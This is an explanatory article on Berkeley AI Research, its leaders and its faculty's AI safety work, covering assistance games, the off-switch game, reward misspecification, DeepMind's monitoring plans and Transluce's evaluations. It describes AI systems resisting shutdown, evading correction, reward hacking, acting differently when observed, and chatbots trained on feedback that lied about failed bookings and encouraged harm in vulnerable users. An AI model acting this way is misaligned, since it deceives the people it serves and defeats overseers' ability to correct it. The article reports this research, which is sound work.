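# Berkeley AI Research (BAIR): its directors, its faculty who work on AI safety, and their views on AI risk

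## What BAIR is, how it formed and who leads it

Berkeley AI Research, or BAIR, is the umbrella laboratory for artificial intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Its professors and students work on computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, planning, control and robotics. Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher, and Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist, lead it. The lab grew out of the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center and took its present name in about 2016. Some of its faculty also work on AI safety, or how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

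BAIR is an umbrella for labs that are each run by one professor, who raises the money, takes on the students and chooses the problems. Abbeel runs the Berkeley Robot Learning Lab, and Anca Dragan, another BAIR professor, runs the InterACT Lab, which studies how robots and people can work around each other. BAIR's members share some space, some industry sponsors and a name to put on their papers. The other professors are a director's colleagues rather than staff, so a director's views on AI risk are personal and don't represent the lab.

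### From the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center to BAIR

The older center's best-known product was Caffe, a free software framework for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Caffe's records are the best public evidence of how the center became BAIR.

Caffe's three core developers described its history in Embedded Vision Alliance's *The Caffe Deep Learning Framework*, an interview from shortly before May 2016. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main yearly image recognition contest, and its creator released the code. Through the spring and summer of 2013 many groups tried to reproduce the result by modifying that code. Yangqing Jia, then a Berkeley PhD student, and Jeff Donahue succeeded, and Darrell's group published a paper, code and trained models under the name DeCAF. Caffe, which was faster and more general, followed in December 2013. Users could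 define a network in a configuration file instead of programming it, and switch from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip by changing one setting. They could also download networks that others had already trained, which saved a great deal of computing. In BVLC's *Releases*, the developers counted nearly 4,000 citations and more than 250 contributors when version 1.0 came out, and named Facebook, NVIDIA and Intel among the companies using it.

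At the time of the interview, the lab went by its old name, usually shortened to BVLC. Its faculty included Darrell, Abbeel and Jitendra Malik, who all later held director titles at BAIR. The lab's work had already spread beyond vision, as the developers mentioned projects in robotics and language. The new name therefore probably reflected existing work as much as any new direction.

The change is visible in Caffe's code. In one edit to fourteen files, BAIR's developers replaced the old initials with the new ones and described BAIR as the "successor to the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center". The version history narrows down the date, since the old name was still in the fifth release candidate, last changed on 20 February 2017, and the new one was in version 1.0, last changed on 15 April 2017. *caffe-contrib 02/08* (Zhou, 2017), a notice from the volunteer who packaged Caffe for the Linux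 distribution Debian, compares the two versions line by line. In Debian's *experimental changelog* (2017), Zhou attributed the difference to a new name for the lab.

The software therefore changed to the new name within a period of about eight weeks in early 2017. The lab itself seems to have changed earlier. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), first posted in November 2016, lists the affiliation "Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) Laboratory". Authors can revise such papers after posting, so the affiliation might be a later addition, but Abbeel's time as co-director also goes back to 2016. Most likely, the lab took its name during 2016 and the Caffe developers adopted it the next spring. The repository is still in a GitHub account under the old name, Berkeley Vision and Learning Center.

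### What the members share, and what they keep

Berkeley Science Review's *intelligent machines* (2017) describes a visit to the Berkeley AI lab on the seventh floor of Sutardja Dai Hall. The visit was largely to Abbeel and "his lab", who were teaching a robot called BRETT basic motor skills, which fits the picture of labs within a lab.

Two years later BAIR got a larger shared space. Fierce Electronics' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*, which carried an announcement by the chip company Wave Computing, describes a new facility of 27,000 square feet (about 2,500 square meters) in the Berkeley Way West building. The plan included places for more than a dozen faculty and 120 students, and an equal number for visitors from partner companies and "from other BAIR labs", which were based outside the building.

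Students are also tied to individual professors. On *Our People*, the staff page of the neighboring Center for Human-Compatible AI, Emma Pierson, a BAIR professor who applies machine learning to inequality and health care, asked would-be PhD students to apply to Berkeley and name her in the application. Funding is often tied to specific projects too. On the site for BAIR's *Caffe* software, the developers thank Amazon Web Services and A9, an Amazon subsidiary, for a research grant to support it. They also thank NVIDIA for donated graphics chips and Darrell, the principal investigator, for guidance.

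The main exception is the BAIR Open Research Commons, a joint program with industry that Berkeley set up in 2019. That June, Facebook AI (2019) announced that it was taking part, along with Amazon, Google, Samsung and Wave Computing. Microsoft is also a partner. Microsoft Research supports the PhD students on its joint projects and gives students and faculty computing time on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

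As Malik explained it for Facebook, a project in the Commons needs a BAIR student, a Berkeley professor and a researcher from the company. Facebook planned to start up to eight of these projects a year for five years. A scientific committee at Facebook, chaired by the researcher Piotr Dollar, was to identify suitable projects.

The publication terms were fairly open. Facebook AI expected everyone to publish the research and release the code. Wave announced that Berkeley and all the commercial partners would jointly share the results and the intellectual property, which Facebook did not mention in its announcement. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can hold rights in published research. But "expected" is weaker than "required", and both announcements are company publicity, not the contract.

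Directors can have some influence on other people's research agendas, since someone has to recruit sponsors and assign desks. But a Commons project begins with a professor and student who want to do it, and at Facebook the company's own committee looked for projects. Sponsors' interests may have more influence on research topics. Facebook listed robotics, computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can), computational linguistics and "other topics". It did not list safety by name, but professors who wanted to work on safety could still raise money elsewhere, and several did.

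BAIR also has a blog, but independent pages establish little about it. A Berkeley student wrote in July 2018 that he and John Canny, a Berkeley professor, had written a post for it the year before, explaining ways to approximate probability distributions that are too hard to compute exactly (danieltakeshi, 2018, *My Blog Posts, in Reverse Chronological Order*). The blog was therefore running by 2017, but this evidence doesn't establish exactly when it started or what its editorial purpose is.

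### The directors

Accounts of who founded BAIR differ slightly in emphasis. Darrell's biography for the 2025 Embedded Vision Summit, a computer vision conference, credits him with founding the lab and calls him its co-leader. In 2019, Facebook AI called Malik "a founding director". According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's staff page, Dragan helped found the lab and serves on its steering committee. These accounts can all be true if several professors built the lab together out of an existing center, and none of them describes the others as joining one person's vision.

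*Pieter Abbeel*, a profile from the University of California research institute CITRIS, still listed Abbeel as co-director in September 2026. The latest dated source for Darrell's title is the 2025 biography. The center's staff page also listed Dragan on the steering committee in September 2026, but the page is unreliable for current roles. It still describes one psychologist's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. Malik was a founding director, but it is unclear whether he holds any office in BAIR in late 2026.

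Darrell received his doctorate from MIT in 1996, taught there from 1999 to 2008 and then moved to Berkeley. He studies how computers recognize what is in an image. He wrote the 2014 paper that introduced R-CNN with Malik, Ross Girshick and Donahue. R-CNN finds objects in an image by proposing regions where an object might be, then running a neural network on each region to decide what, if anything, is there. The R-CNN, DeCAF and Caffe papers each won an award in 2024 for lasting influence. Darrell also leads Berkeley DeepDrive, an industry consortium on automated driving, and helped set up the Commons. He has advised many start-ups, and in 2025 he was president of one he had co-founded, Prompt AI.

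Abbeel came to Berkeley in 2008 from Stanford, where he was Andrew Ng's first PhD student. His early work was on apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's demonstrations. He used it to make model helicopters fly stunts that only exceptional human pilots can manage. His group at Berkeley was the first to get a robot to reliably pick up a crumpled piece of laundry and fold it, and it did much to bring deep reinforcement learning into robotics. His doctoral students included John Schulman and Chelsea Finn, both now prominent researchers. His staff entry at the Center for Human-Compatible AI lists AI safety last among his current interests, after several related to robots and learning methods.

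He has also spent a good part of his career at companies. In 2014 he co-founded Gradescope, which makes software for grading coursework. He worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, then left with three of his students to start Covariant, a robotics company. In August 2024 Amazon licensed Covariant's robot models and hired its founders, including Abbeel. In December 2025 Amazon put him in charge of its work on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and he continued to work on robotics.

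So one of BAIR's two leaders has held a senior post building frontier-scale AI at a company that was among the first sponsors of the Commons. Malik was in a similar position in 2019, when he was both a research director at Facebook AI and a founding director of BAIR. Facebook AI said that professors who worked at both, including Malik, had greatly helped the partnership. Such ties make it harder to treat a director's public remarks as those of a disinterested academic, though they are common in the field and don't show that anyone is paid to hold particular opinions.

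Malik has worked on computer vision since before deep learning. One of his methods, normalized cuts, treats an image as a network of linked pixels and divides it where the links are weak, so that each piece tends to match an object or a surface. Another, anisotropic diffusion, smooths away noise inside regions of an image but keeps their edges sharp. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 2019.

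### BAIR and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

People outside Berkeley easily mix up BAIR with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, or CHAI, and the two do share members. Their purposes are different. BAIR takes in AI research of every kind. CHAI exists for one problem, how to make advanced AI systems that stay beneficial to people, and its founder, Stuart Russell, still directs it. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. (The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave him the director's title in its profile *stuart russell*, current in July 2026.)

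CHAI began in August 2016, around the time that BAIR took its name, with its own funding. TerraSwarm, a program that funded other work of Abbeel's, announced the launch in *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016). The notice lists a $5.5 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder with a long interest in AI risk, and further grants from the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures have since given more than another $12 million. None of these grants depended on BAIR's industry sponsors.

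Unlike BAIR, CHAI also includes researchers from other universities. Its original co-investigators included Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern of Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja of Michigan. They also included Abbeel, Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths from Berkeley, though Griffiths has since moved to Princeton. Pierson belongs to both organizations today.

The clearest administrative link between CHAI and BAIR is Mark Nitzberg, who runs CHAI day to day as its executive director and is also BAIR's head of strategic outreach. He has a doctorate in computer vision and came to the job from Amazon, which had bought his company, a maker of aids for people with poor sight. His two roles show that the organizations cooperate, but they don't give CHAI any say over what BAIR's other professors study. BAIR's directors have no say over that either.

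The research itself is a closer tie. In 2016 and 2017, Abbeel wrote two of the papers that defined CHAI's early program with Russell, Dragan and their student Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Both papers are about machines that are uncertain what people want.

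## Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan: machines that are uncertain about human goals

The two papers grew out of a worry about the usual way of building AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more damage, and it has a reason to stop people from correcting it. Russell proposes building machines whose only purpose is to serve people's goals, but which start out uncertain what those goals are.

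Russell studied physics at Oxford, took his doctorate in computer science at Stanford and has taught at Berkeley since 1986. Generations of students learned from his textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, to think of an AI system as a rational agent that maximizes a given objective. He is now trying to change that framework, and he made the case to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), which rests on three principles. As *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates them, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them.

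Dragan came to the problem from robotics. She earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where she and Siddhartha Srinivasa worked on how a robot can move so that people watching can tell what it is about to do. With Russell, she worked on the reverse problem of how a robot can tell what a person wants.

### Why a wrong objective leads to resistance

Russell's textbook describes a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. An owner who noticed would switch it off. But the robot earns no reward while it is off, so if it can predict the owner's reaction and disable the switch, it will earn more reward by disabling it.

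A machine doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid being switched off, because staying on is useful for almost any objective, as the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008. Russell summarizes this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

### The assistance game

One obvious fix is for the machine to learn the objective by watching people. Russell and Andrew Ng had worked on this in 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, which takes a record of someone's behavior and finds the reward that the behavior would maximize. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two problems with the method. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might copy the goal and seek coffee for itself instead of helping the person get it. The method also assumes that people act as if no robot were there, but someone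 who wants to teach a robot will slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

They therefore defined a game between a human and a robot, which later papers call an assistance game. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how likely each next state is, given the current state and both players' actions. Both players get the same reward,

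$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

which depends on the state $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human cares about. At the start, chance draws $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. The robot has to work it out from what the human does. Since the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, and nobody has to program in either behavior.

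In one example from the paper, the human and then the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, which lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The human can make two items in any mix, and the robot can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that initially considered every value of $\theta$ equally likely would infer from this choice only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 3.2 for a loss of 0.04 on the human's own items.

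So a person who is just doing the task well can be a poor teacher. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the point more generally. If the same action would be best under two different goals, a robot that assumes the human is acting alone can't become certain from that action which goal is right, however rational it takes the human to be.

These games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the only information about the past the robot needs is its current probabilities for $\theta$, which turns the game into a planning problem for a single agent, but solving that problem was still practical only for tiny examples. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.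 Russell and Dragan also co-wrote that paper.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. A robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

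A simple numerical example illustrates the paper's general argument. Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so the robot would do better to switch itself off, which is worth 0. Now suppose the human knows which case is real and always judges correctly. If the robot waits, the human will allow the action in the good case and switch the robot off in the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off, even without a special rule telling it to do so.

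Waiting helps only because the human's decision depends on the value of the action. If chance decided instead, and the robot went ahead with probability $p$, waiting would be worth $-2p$, which is never better than 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

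People make mistakes, of course. Let the human make the wrong call with probability $e$ in either case. The good action then goes ahead with probability $1 - e$ and the bad one with probability $e$, so waiting is worth

$$0.6(1 - e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 20 = 6 - 14e.$$

This reaches 0 when $e$ is 3/7, or about 43%. If the human is wrong more often than that, their input is no use to the robot, which does better to switch itself off.

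That is a wide margin for error, and the failure is safe, but neither holds once the robot is confident that the action is good. If the chance of the good case is 99%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect human is worth 9.9. If the human errs at rate $e$, waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so once the human is wrong more than about 2% of the time, the robot does better to go ahead without asking.

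Sometimes it should. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which has no business offering its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ is how steeply the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, which is a rough measure of good judgment. $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's deference therefore depends on its uncertainty multiplied by the human's competence.

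Designers can't simply make a robot more uncertain, because a robot that is unsure about everything is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for more capable systems. They also noted that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. If there were others, a robot might have reason to disable the off switch, find out more, and only then decide.

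### When the machine is wrong about what it doesn't know

In a sharp early criticism, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey pointed out that the argument works only if the machine is uncertain about the right things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, supported his work.

In his example, $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ and a safe one is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The faulty machine is still properly uncertain about $\theta$, but it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. When $\theta$ is 1, the real result is −50. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can expect to gain from all the other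 cases combined. Adding an off switch doesn't help, since the faulty machine calculates that it should ignore the switch.

Hard-wiring the machine to obey a shutdown order helps, and the human can then get an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works, it will. Carey concluded that designers should want a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, and a machine that has no incentive to remove it even when much of the rest of its code is wrong.

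Russell does not seem to have published a direct reply to Carey. The off-switch paper, which came first, had already warned that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct" and left wrong models to future work. Its implied answer is that designers must represent the machine's uncertainty accurately. Carey objects that they would then have to anticipate everything that could matter, in code without serious bugs. People want an off switch for the times when designers have failed to do this, so the guarantee is weakest when it is most needed. Carey's numbers are invented and can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, but his logic seems right.

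*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that when the human is imperfectly rational, a machine has to model its uncertainty about the human's preferences to stay under supervision. Together with Carey's result, this means that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for keeping the machine under supervision.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more philosophical doubt about assistance games, which assume that the human has some true reward function for the machine to discover. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some human values have no common measure. If he was right, there may be no such function. A machine could be very uncertain about which function is correct and still be wrong to assume that any of them is. More data about human behavior would probably not correct that mistake.

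### Assistance games in Minecraft

For years the theory was well ahead of what people could build. Earlier experiments used small grid worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), by a Berkeley group that includes Russell and Dragan, uses a task in the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human can see the plan. Both place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 space, and the pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each mistake.

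A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network uses the game so far to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero, then uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

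The method also needs a simulated human to train with. The team recorded five people over 18 building sessions and trained a model to imitate them. The model built more slowly than real people, so the team also had it plan ahead somewhat. With this simulated partner, the finished assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. The team compared it with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as companies first train chatbots on examples of good answers. This second assistant built about 3% of the house and saved the human four actions.

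Then 16 people each built a house four times: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Several liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others.

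This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from someone's behavior and be useful while still unsure, which many researchers had doubted. It is weaker evidence about safety, partly because no one tried to switch the assistant off. The test houses were also from the same collection as the training houses, though new to the assistant, so its initial expectations were roughly right, and Carey argued that designers can't count on that.

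Using assistance games to train language models is still a proposal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating each chat message as a move in the game and hiding a description of the user's task from the assistant. At the end, a second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear.

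### When feedback becomes the goal

The proposal is meant to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it toward answers they rate highly. In an assistance game, people's actions are evidence about the goal, whereas with human feedback the rating itself is the goal, and the model can do well by misleading the raters.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan, tested how far this can go in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models simulating users. The conversations were therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and political questions.

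Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. When the booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In the therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use or violence if the user seemed to want encouragement. The team then made only 2% of the simulated users in these conversations vulnerable to such encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from hints about their character and behaved well with everyone else.

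Two safeguards worked less well than the team expected. The first was mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this data made up three quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The second was having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about bookings to steering users away from making them, which is harder to catch.

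No real users took part, and the team picked settings in which it expected trouble. It admitted that the setting involving risky choices was unrealistic. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards, though several Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. So we can't infer from the study how often commercial chatbots manipulate people. But it shows that a fairly simple training method can lead even an initially well-behaved model to manipulate people when manipulation is rewarded. The team did not test whether an assistance game would have prevented this.

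### Dragan at Google DeepMind

Dragan joined Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, around the start of 2024 to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. She continued her Berkeley research for at least part of the time since. In April 2025, the AssistanceZero paper listed her affiliation as Berkeley, while a Google DeepMind paper listed her under the company. She was still writing for Google in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to safety and security for a new model. Her standing at Berkeley in late 2026 is less clear. Even if she was still on BAIR's steering committee, she may have been on leave rather than teaching.

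*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) is the best guide to the ideas Dragan brought from Berkeley to Google DeepMind. It describes how the company plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dragan is the last of the paper's many authors, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. The first author, Rohin Shah, did his doctorate at Berkeley and had also published on assistance games.

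Assistance games still play a small part in the paper. It cites the 2016 work for the idea that uncertainty about goals can bring "some of the benefits" of corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept correction, but adds that corrigibility need not arise by default. The paper also suggests training systems to check with the user before any important and irreversible action, which is close to the robot's choice to wait in the off-switch game. But the developer would train this behavior directly, so it wouldn't have to follow from the machine's own calculation.

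Shah and colleagues wanted methods that a company could quickly add to its existing training, because they thought it plausible that very powerful systems would arrive by 2030. That counts against assistance games, which would need a different kind of training. The first line of defense they propose is to train the model well, with AI helping people judge its work. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The second line assumes this training has failed. It treats the model like an untrusted employee, with limited access, detailed logs and constant monitoring.

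Uncertainty still matters in this plan, but much of it has moved from the assistant to the system that monitors it. A monitor that takes little compute checks everything and passes the cases it is unsure about to one that takes more. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that language models are unreliable at reporting how sure they are, and that a misaligned model might detect that it is being observed and behave differently as a result.

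The second line of defense comes closer to what Carey asked for than anything in the 2016 papers, because it is supposed to work even when the model's goals are wrong. But it is much more complicated than his small, verifiable module, and it relies partly on other AI systems that could have faults of their own. It also depends on people being able to see what a model is doing. Dragan and Shah address this in "The case for reasoning transparency", an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's outlet for writing about AGI. They argue that developers should try to preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning so they can check it for scheming and deception.

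## Jacob Steinhardt and Sergey Levine: testing language models and training robots

Jacob Steinhardt, another BAIR professor, studies how people can tell that an AI system is going wrong, ideally before it does any damage. Sergey Levine, also at BAIR, mostly works on getting robots to learn. He has also worked on the problem of machines exploiting errors in their own estimates, which is similar to one Steinhardt has studied.

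Steinhardt was an undergraduate at MIT, earned his doctorate at Stanford and then worked at OpenAI. In its profile *Jacob Steinhardt*, the AI safety nonprofit LawZero credits him with co-writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda, and designing MMLU, a widely used test for language models.

### Wrong rewards and more capable agents

Designers often can't measure what they want, so they reward a machine for something easier to measure. The machine may then score well without doing what they wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether reward hacking gets worse as the machine becomes more capable.

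They used four simulators: road traffic that includes some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, or proxies, for these simulators, each differing from a "true" reward in a known way. Some proxies gave the right concerns the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured speed on only part of the road. The team trained agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, they also varied how long the agent trained, how finely it could control its actions, and how good its information was.

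In the best-known example, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward was higher for shorter commutes, but the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars on the highway go 60 miles an hour if the last car stays on the ramp, and all 20 go 50 if it merges. Stopping the last car raises the average speed from 50 to 57, but that car never finishes its commute.

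In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those, it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, because the agent had switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues called these shifts phase transitions. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of the abrupt drops.

Three of the four phase transitions came from the traffic simulator, so it is hard to say how common they are elsewhere. In the merging example, the proxy was negatively correlated with the true reward, so a designer who compared the two could have spotted the problem. But agents also hacked proxies that were positively correlated with the true reward, so this check wouldn't catch every case.

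Some of the failures are also debatable. In the diabetes task, larger networks did more to reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin, which cost more than it saved on emergency care. Pan and colleagues counted this as misaligned because they had defined the true goal as low cost. Many patients would prefer this treatment if they could afford it. In the COVID-19 task, the larger network restricted people's movements early, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did badly on the true reward, which also counted the political damage of imposing restrictions before the public could see an outbreak. The experiments show that capable agents will sacrifice whatever the designers left out, but how much this matters depends on what was left out.

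The team also tried to detect bad agents automatically. Their detectors measured how differently an agent would act from a fairly small agent that people had checked, given the same situations. Every detector did poorly on at least one task. One gave a bad agent a higher suspicion score than a good one 89% of the time in a traffic bottleneck task, but only 45% of the time in the COVID-19 task, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

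### Abrupt change and forecasting

Steinhardt made a broader argument in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts from early 2022. The title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a change in quantity can produce new kinds of behavior. Steinhardt calls the appearance of such behavior "emergence" and uses "phase transition" only when it is sudden.

Steinhardt's main post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, draws on four examples from machine learning. Cheaper storage made it practical to learn from large amounts of data in the 1990s, and cheaper computing made deep neural networks practical by about 2015. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, though nobody had trained it to. Its score on a standard translation measure rose from 5 to 25 when the number of parameters,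 the adjustable numbers in a network, rose from 100 million to 400 million. The last example is "grokking", from 2021. After 1,000 steps of training on certain logic and math problems, small networks were perfect on the problems they had seen but did very badly on new ones. At around 100,000 steps their scores on new problems suddenly began to rise, and by a million steps they were nearly perfect.

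Most machine learning researchers forecast by extending past trends. Steinhardt is sympathetic to this approach but thinks it contradicts itself if used alone, because one of the trends is that trends keep breaking. He wants researchers to give more weight to philosophical reasoning, such as thought experiments about what a very capable system would do. In a discussion under the post, he said he gives 70% weight to data and 30% to philosophy. He thought the reverse was also reasonable, but that giving 95% to either was not.

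In the series' *Appendix*, he conceded that four examples are weak support for this and turned to other sciences, especially biology, where emergence is common. That makes emergence a sensible default expectation for machine learning, but it isn't enough to predict which abilities will appear or when.

A more serious objection came from Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, they found that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of a sum right. If it gets each digit right 70% of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit this rises to 35%, and at 99% to 90%.

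This weakens the evidence from language tests, but not the highway result, where the agents' behavior itself changed. The all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters, since a bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong. The best response is probably to track the steadier measure underlying that score. Steinhardt suggested something similar in a later post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*. Larger models get predictably better at predicting text, so forecasters can ask which new abilities would improve text prediction.

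*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) objects to how the word "emergence" is used for language models. In the sciences, emergence means at least that a system has reorganized so that a simpler description is enough to predict it. By that standard, a surprising jump in a test score isn't evidence of emergence, though it may still be a problem for anyone responsible for safety.

### Transluce

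If past trends don't give reliable warning, someone has to keep testing new models. Steinhardt now does this mainly through Transluce, a nonprofit lab he launched with Sarah Schwettmann in October 2024 and leads as CEO. In their founding letter, they pointed out that even experts can't reliably predict how AI systems will behave once people are using them, and argued that the public should have a say in how society decides which models are safe to release. The lab builds tools for studying models, including AI systems trained to investigate others, and publishes its own tests.

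One of the largest, from August 2026, tested how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. Transluce wrote profiles for 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult, and had them hold more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. AI judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviors, which the lab had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory.

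The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they did worse when a request looked like an ordinary task, such as creative writing that might be about the user's own death.

Newer models did better here, unlike in the highway example, probably in part because developers had learned of the problem and worked on it. The rates don't apply to ordinary users because so many of the simulated users were hard cases. Transluce could reach the older models only through the interface for software developers, so those models may have behaved differently in the apps most people used.

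Transluce depends on AI companies for some of its access and on their employees for some of its money. It disclosed in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. It received no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. It bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

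Transluce's next project is a six-week assessment inside OpenAI, starting in early December 2026. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will be able to read the models' unedited reasoning, including that of at least one internal-only model. But OpenAI must approve the staff, can request redactions of non-public information, and has barred Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce can publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

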